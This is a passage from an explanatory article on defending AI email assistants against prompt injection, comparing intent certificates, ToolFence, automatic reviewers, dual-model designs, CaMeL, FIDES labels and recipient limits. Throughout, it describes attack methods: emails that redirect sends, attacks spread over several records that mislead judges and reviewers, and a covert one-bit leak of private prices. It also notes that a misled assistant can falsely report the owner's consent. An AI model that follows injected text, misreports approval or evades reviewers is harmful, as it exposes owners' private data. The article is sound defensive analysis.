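Here *x* is the proposed call, *e* is the model's explanation, *C* is the gateway's record of the user's intent, and *b* is the limit in each. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to export up to 20 emails:

| Emails in the call, *b*(*x*) | Emails claimed, *b*(*e*) | Emails requested, *b*(*C*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 20 | Within the bound |
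| 500 | 20 | 20 | Denied, because the call exceeds the claim |
| 500 | 500 | 20 | Denied, because the claim exceeds the request |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | Denied, because the call exceeds the claim |

In the third row, the model described its call truthfully, but the gateway still refused it. The 15 emails in the first row might also go to the owner for review, since exporting is a high-risk operation.

Together, the two inequalities imply that *b*(*x*) ≤ *b*(*C*), which the gateway could check without any explanation from the model. The protection against exporting 500 emails therefore comes from the record of the request. The explanation only adds grounds for refusal, as in the last row, where the call was within the request but the model misdescribed it. Such a mismatch may be an early sign that something has gone wrong.

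### What 136 authored scenarios can show

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, 17 for each of eight kinds of task, such as exporting records or creating an appointment. None of the eight was sending email. The full check gave the specified result in every scenario. It denied all 96 clear contradictions and sent all 32 uncertain cases for review. Of the eight legitimate actions, it allowed five and sent three for review.

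The program's perfect score is limited evidence that the rules work, because the researchers took the expected answers from the same rules that the program implements. The test can reveal coding errors and show what each rule contributes. For example, a simpler version of the program that compared the explanation with the call, but not with the user's request, allowed 36.5% of the contradictions. The test can't show how often the rules would stop an attacker who had studied them, or whether the gateway's facts would be accurate in a real mailbox.

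The results were weaker when language models had to write the explanations. Four hosted models received the required format and all the relevant facts for 12 invented tasks. The check reached the intended result in 71 of 96 first attempts. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B each succeeded in all 24 attempts, but Nemotron 3 Nano succeeded in only 7, often because its output didn't fit the format. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 16, and the other 8 failed because of the hosting service. After the models received feedback and a second try, the total fell to 66. Models that were given a faulty explanation to start from repaired the fault in 19 of 32 attempts.

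These failures cost usefulness more than security. Of the 64 initial and repair attempts that should have ended in denial, the check allowed none.

The researchers also adapted 12 attacks from AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rule for high-risk tools alone would have sent all 12 for review, while the full check denied them outright. The difference matters if the reviewer is a tired user who might approve some of them.

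### Deriving the purpose from the user's request

Both the bound and the other checks rely on an accurate record of what the user wants, which Zhu and Wang call an intent certificate. The gateway creates it from the user's authenticated message and treats emails, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted, so the stranger's text can't add a purpose. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, the data they may access, limits on their effects and an expiry time.

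The gateway uses the certificate twice. Before the model chooses a tool, the gateway hides any that the request doesn't need. If the owner asked only for a summary, for example, the assistant wouldn't see a forwarding tool. When the model proposes a call, the gateway checks the details against the certificate, because a permitted tool can still do too much. In a small test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, hiding tools left two unsafe actions, while checking each call left none.

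A certificate can only narrow the access the user has already granted. Keeping the assistant within her request is harder, because the certificate must also describe that request correctly. "Answer the supplier" doesn't specify the supplier's address, and "Deal with my inbox" either permits almost any reply or requires the gateway to ask what she means. For a task with several steps, Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step, so that permission to search doesn't also allow the assistant to delete.

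In Zhu and Wang's scripted test of 176 tasks, certificates they had written themselves reduced a combined measure of unneeded tools and unjustified actions from 100% to zero. The measure started at 100% because it counted any task in which the model could see a high-risk tool it didn't need. Even without certificates, no unsafe action ran, because the existing gateway turned risky actions into drafts.

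The 306 trials with real models are more informative. No unsafe action ran in these either, but in 9–27% of attack and mismatch cases, the gateway accepted an action that exceeded the request and saved it as a draft. Correcting the certificates with stricter rules removed these drafts but substantially reduced the amount of work completed, and the researchers wrote those rules after seeing the failures. In a mailbox, a draft addressed to the stranger does no harm until someone sends it, but an owner working through twenty drafts might send it.

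### ToolFence and the source of each argument

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses attacks that use the right tool with the wrong details. For example, the stranger might get the assistant to send the supplier's answer to the stranger's own address. A check on the tool's name alone would not distinguish this from an ordinary reply.

ToolFence works in four steps:

1. A language model converts the user's request into a list of permitted calls. It receives the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but no outside content.
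2. For each sensitive argument, the list gives either an exact value or the source the value must come from. It also limits how often the assistant may make the call.
3. Before each call, ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left.
4. If the assistant needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model judges whether the request requires it. If that model approves, the code adds a narrow permission and checks the call again.

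The second step could solve the problem of the supplier's missing address if the owner's contacts include it. Taking the address from the mailbox would be riskier, because if the rule accepted any sender among the unread messages, it would also accept the stranger's address.

On AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using Llama 3.3 70B and a benchmark that includes both injected content and false memories:

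| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without new permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The argument checks provide most of the security. Without them, nearly five times as many attacks succeed. The ability to add permissions makes the system usable, because the initial list often leaves out a step the task needs.

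That flexibility is also a weakness. On a benchmark of long attacks, which spread their instructions over several records, 29.4% still succeeded against Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%, and 38.3% against Llama, down from 82.1%. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the judge may approve it.

ToolFence also can't correct a false detail in the user's request. In a separate test of 285 unauthorised proposals, it let five through, all from a task in which the user's message said the attacker's account belonged to a new landlord. It also wouldn't protect an owner who copied a fraudulent address from an email into her request.

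### Automatic reviewers in Claude and Codex

Commercial products mostly use the third kind of justification, in which a language model acts as an automatic reviewer and allows, denies or escalates each action in place of the user. The reviewer can handle vague requests and needs no list of permitted calls.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's optional reviewer handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person, including connected-app calls that need approval. Claude's reviewer is the automated check in Auto mode. When Claude works in Chrome, a similar setting, "Automatically approve", is the default in the Cowork side panel. Anthropic says this setting checks each action for signs of data theft or injection.

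The two companies give their reviewers different evidence:

| Evidence | Claude Code's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The proposed action and earlier tool calls | Yes | Yes, where relevant |
| The agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Tool outputs, such as the text of emails | No | Yes, where relevant |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

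Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes tool outputs because hostile text usually arrives there, and a separate scanner checks them before they reach the agent. When Anthropic tried giving the reviewer more of the conversation, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

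In the invoice case, a reviewer given the same evidence as Claude Code's reviewer would have the owner's request and the call to forward her invoices, and could detect that they don't match. It would have more trouble with the legitimate reply because, without the supplier's message, it couldn't confirm that the address in the call is the supplier's. Codex's reviewer could look it up, but might process the stranger's instructions while doing so.

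### What the reviewers catch

Claude Code's reviewer runs in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reconsiders with written reasoning. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

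In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to a deletion. A reviewer could make the same mistake when an owner asks her assistant to "sort out the invoices". Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the reviewer is designed never to approve. In August, it reported that the miss rate on attacks from the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after changes prompted by Apollo's attacks.

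OpenAI's figures look better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented actions that went too far and 99.3% of invented injection cases. The second figure covers running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, although the researchers considered many of the extra misses minor. They also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

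All of these figures come from coding agents. Neither company has published a comparable test on email, where a harmful action may differ from a harmless one only in its recipient.

### Fewer interruptions, less to see

Automatic review removes nearly all approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within set limits and needed no approval. Without automatic review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

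This is a large gain for people who would otherwise stop checking prompts or turn them off. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

But the user no longer learns what the agent is about to do. The 713 approvals passed without her involvement, and if one was wrong, she would have to find it in a log afterwards. She also can't predict the next decision, because it depends on how a model interprets her words. Michael and Roesner raised this objection after their product tests. Codex does let users see recent denials and approve one for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. Codex has no equivalent screen for checking an approval before it takes effect.

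For email, a log is a poor substitute for an approval prompt, because the owner can't take back her invoices once they are sent. If the product allows it, she can get most of the convenience by leaving routine actions to the reviewer and approving forwarding and messages to new recipients herself.

### When one email misleads both models

A second model that reviews the assistant's actions helps only if it doesn't fail on the same attacks as the assistant. The chance of a loss is *p* × *r*, where *p* is the chance that an attack diverts the assistant and *r* is the chance that the resulting action gets past the reviewer. The reviewer's average miss rate may underestimate *r*, because an email that deceives one model may be unusually good at deceiving another.

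A test commissioned by Anthropic gives a rough idea of the difference. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% when it used its automatic reviewer. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an *r* of about 31%, compared with the 0.7% of injection cases that the reviewer missed in OpenAI's own test.

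The gap has several possible causes besides shared weaknesses. The attacks were different, OpenAI's test was a few months older, and some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer, which checks only actions that need approval. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic review. With no reviewer and no other added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence of how much Claude's reviewer contributed. The attackers had also developed their attacks on an older Claude model.

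Anthropic withholds the emails from the reviewer, which removes the most direct way for one message to mislead both models. The stranger can still influence the call that the reviewer judges. If he gets the assistant to send a plausible reply to an address resembling the supplier's, a reviewer that hasn't seen the supplier's message has nothing to compare the address with.

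## Separating the reading of untrusted mail from the power to act

Even if an automatic reviewer never receives the stranger's email, the assistant under review still reads it and has access to the tools. A stricter approach splits the assistant into two parts, one that reads outside mail but cannot send anything and one that can send but never receives the mail.

This is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone.

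### What the two parties must not share

In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder compared the idea to a lock with two keys. If different people hold the keys, one accident, deception or breach of trust isn't enough to open the lock. Clark and Wilson applied the idea to business software in 1987. When a firm buys goods, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, so an employee who invents a supplier can't also pay it. The protection fails if the employees collude. Control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, calls for organisations to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights to match.

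Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, turn this into two rules for software agents. A party that can write an action may not also authorise it, and a process that can read private data may not also send it. The second rule would stop the theft in the invoice case, because the process that opened the invoices could not send them.

Using two models instead of one adds little protection by itself. If both models process a stranger's email, it may mislead both. If the model that reads the email can also send email, it can act on the stranger's request without the other model. If it can pass unrestricted text to the model that holds the tools, it can relay the request in its own words. Having a person approve each email is a more familiar safeguard, but it has the same weakness if that person relies on the assistant's account of what it is doing.

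Two agents that can instruct each other may therefore act as one agent with the permissions of both. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats messages between agents as a route for confused-deputy attacks. It cites a precedent on Android phones, where an app that can read a user's Gmail credentials and another that can reach the internet can together send the credentials out, though neither could alone. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this kind of attack. The paper's system, SEAgent, tracks the whole path that information takes through agents and tools.

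Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested the approach on operating-system tasks. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, with 11.1% of benign tasks denied, but much of the final drop came from a sandbox that limits what programs can access.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building an assistant from two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the owner's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model processes outside text and has no tools. The controller runs the calls, stores the results under names such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the names.

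The owner's request for a summary and a reply to the supplier would run like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the unread messages. The controller fetches them and stores them as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the messages to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model requests a draft reply to the supplier's question. The controller stores the draft as $VAR3.
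4. The privileged model tells the controller to show the owner $VAR2 and to send $VAR3 to the supplier's address in her contacts.

The stranger's request for invoices reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The privileged model chooses every tool call without processing any of the mail.

Willison allows one exception to the rule that outside text never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it on. Willison later described a related pattern that uses restricted answers to find a month's invoices and send them to an accounting department. A separate sub-agent processes each file and returns only "yes" or "no". Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be wrongly included or left out, but it can't change the answer for any other file or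 the address that the invoices go to.

The pattern leaves a risk wherever the privileged model uses an answer it can't inspect. Dongol models an agent that gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply, and sends whatever comes back. The injection gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends as planned, so the attack adds no tool call. In the invoice case, the reply to the supplier could leak other people's messages in the same way if the controller gave the quarantined model the whole inbox to draft from. Taking the recipient's address from the quarantined model would be worse, since the stranger could supply his own.

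Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. It also doesn't protect an owner who copies hostile text into her own request.

He proposed the pattern without measuring it. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version in which nothing passed from the quarantined model to the privileged one. The agents had to fix software bugs described in reports that contained injected instructions. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks because it had no information from the bug reports. An agent without defences completed 61.2%. A mailbox assistant would have the same trouble replying to a question it couldn't see, so a useful design has to let some information through.

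### CaMeL's plan, made before the mail arrives

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses the gap in the dual-model pattern. According to Willison, it converts the user's request into steps in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs. One of its example requests is to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The plan is clear from the request, but Bob's address and the document's name have to come from data that someone else may have written.

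As before, a privileged model writes the program from the request alone, and a quarantined model extracts details from outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with where it came from and who may receive it, and checks those tags against a policy before each call. For the invoice case, the program would fetch the unread mail, summarise it, find the supplier's question and send one reply. It would have no step that forwards invoices, and text in an email could not add such a step.

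Dongol proved that, in the model described above, tags of this kind prevent the leak through a quoted note however the quarantined model behaves. Any answer computed from private notes is itself private, so the software blocks it from being sent to an outsider. But the software also blocks the honest reply, because that reply was computed from the notes too. It would likewise block the owner's reply to her supplier if the quarantined model had her private files in its input when it wrote the draft.

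Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against the same model without defences, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computing costs, they let CaMeL retry a failed program only three times instead of ten, and they say it would otherwise have completed about 35% of tasks. Even at 35%, CaMeL would complete over two-fifths fewer tasks than the undefended model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might write better programs.

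Some of the drawbacks come from planning in advance. An assistant can write a program for "Summarise my unread mail and answer the supplier" before opening the inbox, but it can't do so for "Deal with whatever came in overnight", because the right steps depend on what the messages contain.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the assistant plan as it goes. It uses information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin and secrecy and checking those labels before allowing the data to influence an action or leave the system.

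Every piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the assistant combines several pieces, the labels combine as well:

- If any piece is untrusted, the result is untrusted.
- Only people who may read every piece may read the result, so its readers are *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₖ, where *R*ᵢ is the set of readers of piece *i*.

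In FIDES, a language model called the planner chooses the tool calls. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides that data in a variable, as in the dual-model pattern. It leaves the rest visible, so the planner may still see an email's trusted timestamp but not its body. A quarantined model can answer questions about the hidden text, and its answers go into new variables with their own labels.

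The planner can also open a variable and process the contents, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels. Once the conversation is labeled untrusted, the policy blocks any consequential call, such as a payment.

FIDES can ease this trade-off by limiting the form of an answer. Suppose the owner asks for a calendar entry if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model tells the planner only "yes" or "no", and a policy may let the planner act on that because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar. A stranger could still cause an unwanted entry with false details, but couldn't redirect the planner to another task.

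### The invoice case with labels

Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts a message based on untrusted text. Combined with their rule on readers, this gives a policy for email. The software allows a send only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and the recipient is entitled to read everything in the body. If *C* is the set of recipients, the condition on readers is:

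*C* ⊆ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₖ

The planner must also have chosen to send the email before any untrusted text entered its conversation. Suppose the owner's data has these labels, and outsiders can't edit her contacts:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's address in her contacts | Trusted | Owner, supplier |
| Supplier's message | Untrusted | Owner, supplier |
| Delivery schedule | Trusted | Owner, supplier |
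| Stranger's message | Untrusted | Owner, stranger |
| Recent invoices | Trusted | Owner, accountant |

The policy would then treat five possible emails as follows:

| Email | Source of the address | Who may read the whole body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date to the supplier | Contacts | Owner, supplier | Allowed |
| Invoices to the stranger | Stranger's message | Owner, accountant | Refused for both reasons |
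| Invoices to the supplier | Contacts | Owner, accountant | Refused, because the supplier may not read them |
| Summary of all unread mail to the supplier | Contacts | Owner | Refused, because the supplier may not read the stranger's message |
| Delivery date to a new address that the supplier gives in his message | Supplier's message | Owner, supplier | Refused, because the address is untrusted |

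The theft fails however persuasive the stranger's email is, because the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The check still allows the honest reply, which OAuth scopes can't distinguish from the theft.

The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the owner would have to confirm a supplier's new address herself, even when the change is genuine. That check is also how she would catch a fraudster posing as the supplier. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address with DMARC, an email standard, which might justify marking some addresses as trusted. But DMARC confirms only that a message came from the domain it names, so a stranger writing from his own domain would pass.

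The owner may also want to break the rule on readers, such as by sending the supplier an old invoice to settle a dispute. A policy could allow this when her own request calls for it and no untrusted text has entered the planner's conversation. Costa and colleagues explain that a release under those conditions is probably intentional.

The policy doesn't require the body to be trusted, because the assistant couldn't answer mail if it did. A hostile message might therefore still produce a reply with the wrong delivery date. The labels also have to be right. If someone marks a shared folder containing the invoices as readable by the supplier, the software will let the assistant send them to the supplier.

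### What the labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the results for the benchmark's workspace tasks, which include email and calendar work. "Variables alone" means the planner can pass hidden data along but cannot query it.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
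| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 33 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 0 |
| Variables alone, with label checks | 48.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 1 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 0 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, because the first email it processed made the whole conversation untrusted. Hiding the text from the agent and having the quarantined model answer questions about it recovered more than half of the loss.

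Across all four groups of tasks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. However, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were tailored to the test. The zero also excludes three successes that AgentDojo counted against the full system, all in its Slack tasks. The researchers inspected the successes that remained under label checks and ruled them out, for example because the policy permitted the action or had already blocked it.

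Better models should be able to complete some of the failed tasks. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of variables or opened data it didn't need. In the travel tasks, replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

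How much an owner loses therefore depends on what she asks the assistant to do. The researchers classified only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as ones where the planner has to know the contents of the data to choose its next step, compared with 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. The design works well for summaries and replies to named people, but it would often block an assistant that is meant to carry out whatever requests arrive in the owner's mail.

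### Meta's Rule of Two

FIDES needs a label on every piece of data, and few mail products supply them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler rule that a developer can apply to a whole session. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
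- It changes state or communicates externally.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise any task that needs all three, for instance by approving actions. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also includes changing state, so it covers an email that gets an assistant to delete messages.

Meta uses an email assistant as its example. Applied to the owner's mailbox, the rule gives:

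| Session | Untrusted input | Private data | Can change or send | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise unread mail | Yes | Yes | No | Can run alone |
| Send a reply that the owner dictates | No | Yes | Yes | Can run alone |
| Summarise unread mail and answer the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |

The same model can read and send mail, as long as it does so in different sessions. The only information that passes between them is what the owner types after seeing the summary. The assistant can then no longer answer her mail without her, which is its main convenience.

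Dongol gives this kind of separation in time a formal basis. The paper defines a fence as a rule that permanently removes every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads outside text. It proves that with a fence, an injection can't make the agent reveal anything that the user's own task wouldn't have revealed. The result holds for any plan, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that the private data doesn't influence whether or when the model follows the injection.

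The agent's ability to act has to be restricted before it first reads outside text. If the agent reads an email, then opens a private file, and only then loses its send tool, an injected instruction can trigger a send before the tool is removed. Removing the tool after the email but before the file is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from earlier.

An assistant that works all day eventually needs its tools back. In Dongol's analysis, restoring them is safe only in a fresh session that has cleared everything the model kept from outside text. Saved memories can break that condition. In a 2024 attack that worked much like ZombieAgent, ChatGPT loaded a stored instruction into every later conversation and leaked the user's messages through image addresses. Dongol proposes treating the memory as outside text, so that loading it also removes the assistant's ability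 to fetch images or save new memories.

The diagram that Conffab reproduces labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. If a session reads untrusted mail and private files but can't send anything, its summary could still include a stranger's false claim that the owner's supplier has a new address. If she believes the summary and dictates a reply to that address, she gives the stranger's address to a session that can send mail.

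### Twin Agent's short hints

Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues published in July 2026, lets the agent that reads untrusted content send short free-text hints to the agent that acts. The Explore Agent processes outside content but can't carry out privileged actions, while the Safe Agent has the tools but never receives that content. Before each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters about what to do next.

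The hints can be short because the two agents already share most of their context. In the invoice case, the Explore Agent would only need to tell the Safe Agent that the supplier is asking about the delivery date, rather than summarise the inbox.

The security argument is empirical. Current models are hard to attack, and the attacks that work tend to be long. A separate detector also checks each hint and blocks suspicious ones, so an attacker would need a short text that passes the detector and still misleads the Safe Agent.

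On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters, the results were:

| Tasks | Completed, no defence | Completed, Twin Agent | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 65.0% | 67.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 66.7% | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 40.0% | 55.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
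| All | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent completed slightly more tasks overall than the undefended agent and about twice as many as CaMeL, but its performance dropped sharply on the Slack tasks. Running two agents also costs more, and the price per task roughly doubled on software repairs.

These attacks were fixed texts written for other systems. Hu and colleagues also attacked the design with full knowledge of how it works, using software repairs and hints of up to 100 characters. They first optimised short messages against the Safe Agent, then got the Explore Agent to pass them on every time. The detector let hostile hints through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those, or 4.7% of the total. When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded. They attribute the defence's failures to chance, but an attacker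 may be able to try again by sending another email.

Email may be harder to protect in this way than software. The Safe Agent could check a hint about a bug against the code, and usually did, but it has no comparable way to check a hint that a client's accountant needs the recent invoices. A hundred characters is enough for an address and a plausible reason. Hu and colleagues didn't run their tailored attack on email tasks, and they acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee. An owner could combine the design with the label policy, so that no hint could supply a recipient.

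### When the choice of message leaks

Private data can leak even when every label is correct. Labels track where data moves, but a private value can also influence which action the assistant takes, and an outsider who observes the action may be able to work out the value.

Dongol demonstrates this with an agent that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are public, so each message passes the tag check. But the quarantined model has the user's private notes as well as the outsider's email, and an injection can make its answer depend on the notes. The outsider then learns something about the notes from the number.

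For a mailbox, suppose the owner asks her assistant to look at a supplier's price offer and send one of two standard replies. It should ask him to phone her if the offer is complete, and otherwise thank him and promise to be in touch. The assistant gives the quarantined model the offer and, for background, her purchasing notes, which contain a rival's price. Someone at the supplier has planted an instruction in the offer that ties the answer to that price:

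| Rival's price | Reply the supplier receives | Private data in the reply | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | Request to phone | None | Passes |
| $10,000 or more | Thanks | None | Passes |

The recipient is trusted and may read either reply in full, but the one he gets still tells him whether his rival's price is above or below $10,000. A choice between two replies reveals at most one bit, and a choice among *k* standard replies up to log₂ *k* bits. The supplier can halve the range with every answer by sending revised offers with a different threshold each time, so ten replies are enough to pick out one price from 1,024 possibilities.

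Reducing the choice to sending a reply or staying silent wouldn't help, because silence is informative too.

Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak in FIDES. Ruling it out completely would mean forbidding almost any action an outsider can observe once the assistant has read something private, so the owner's assistant could never answer anyone after opening her files. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them. In the example, both standard replies would count as private, and the software would refuse to send either. Dongol says this mode is designed to close the leak but hasn't modelled the mode itself.

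A simpler fix in this example is to withhold the notes from the quarantined model. It doesn't need them to judge whether the offer is complete, and without them its answer can't depend on the rival's price. This doesn't work if the owner wants the reply to depend on private information, for instance if she wants to accept any offer that beats the rival's. Then, even without an attack, her reply reveals something about the rival's price, and a supplier who can keep revising his offer can find it.

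## Restricting recipients, links and other ways out

Some outside text can influence what an assistant does despite labels and separate models. Another group of safeguards limits what the assistant can send even if it has been misled.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a customer service worker whom some callers will deceive. The employer's software caps the refunds she can give, which limits the money lost to a successful lie. OpenAI explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the assistant, and a sink, which is an operation that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the invoice case, the stranger's email is the source and send_email is the sink.

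Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A classifier that flags hostile emails is probabilistic. Ordinary code can deterministically block a route by which data could leave, but the guarantee covers only that route.

### Leaving drafts instead of sending

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector for the email service Proton Mail. Its developer writes that he couldn't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions, so he tried to leave those instructions with nothing to use. The connector has five main limits:

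| Limit | What the connector does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Marks text from attachments as untrusted | The model may ignore the label |
| Tool setting | Withholds the sending tools under two of three settings | The third setting, "full", includes them |
| Recipient check | Refuses addresses that it has seen only in the text of a message or in an attachment | It accepts addresses from message headers, including a stranger's |
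| Sender check | Sends only from the owner's own listed addresses | It doesn't limit what an email contains |
| Confirmation | Refuses to send until the assistant reports that the owner has agreed | A misled assistant can report this falsely |

Under the "organise" setting, the assistant can file, label and draft mail, but the connector doesn't give it any of the five sending tools. The owner could still get her summary and a draft reply to the supplier. At worst, the stranger's request would produce a second draft, which would go out only if she sent it herself. The setting also prevents the assistant from answering anyone while she is away.

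Considus argues that removing a tool is better than refusing to use it, because an attacker can talk a model out of a refusal. This is true when the model makes the decision, but a refusal in ordinary code, such as the connector's own recipient check, is just as firm as a missing tool.

Microsoft uses the same approach in Outlook, where Copilot writes the draft and the user has to send it. Microsoft thinks this kind of approval could be very effective but gives no figures. Drafts also need protection from other leaks. PromptArmor found that images in Notion's mail drafts could leak data before anyone sent the email.

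### Limiting who can receive mail

Considus's connector records where each address appeared. The assistant can write to an address that has appeared in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To line, but not to one that has appeared only in a message's text or an attachment. To allow such an address, the owner adds it to a configuration file that the assistant can't access.

This stops the theft if the stranger's message asks for the invoices to go to a separate address in its text. It doesn't stop the theft if he wants them at the address he wrote from, which the connector has seen in a header. Other rules draw the line elsewhere:

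| Who may receive mail | Reply to the supplier | Invoices to the stranger's own address | Legitimate email it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the owner typed in her request | Blocked, because she didn't type his address | Blocked | Most replies to unread mail |
| Anyone in a message header | Allowed | Allowed | A note to a colleague whose address the supplier gives in his text |
| Anyone she has written to before | Allowed | Blocked | The first reply to a new customer |
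| A fixed list | Allowed if he is on it | Blocked | Anything to a person she hasn't added |

The third rule is probably the best default for this firm, with the owner approving each new recipient. The mail software would check the proposed address against those she had personally emailed, so that one mistaken email from the assistant couldn't make a stranger a known contact.

*Restrict AI agent email recipients*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email software, describes putting a fixed list of allowed domains in a separate service between the agent and the mail provider. The service checks the To, Cc and Bcc fields and refuses any domain that isn't listed. This works well for a company that writes only to its own staff and one client. But if the owner's supplier uses Gmail, adding gmail.com would allow email to anyone with a free account, so she would need to list full addresses.

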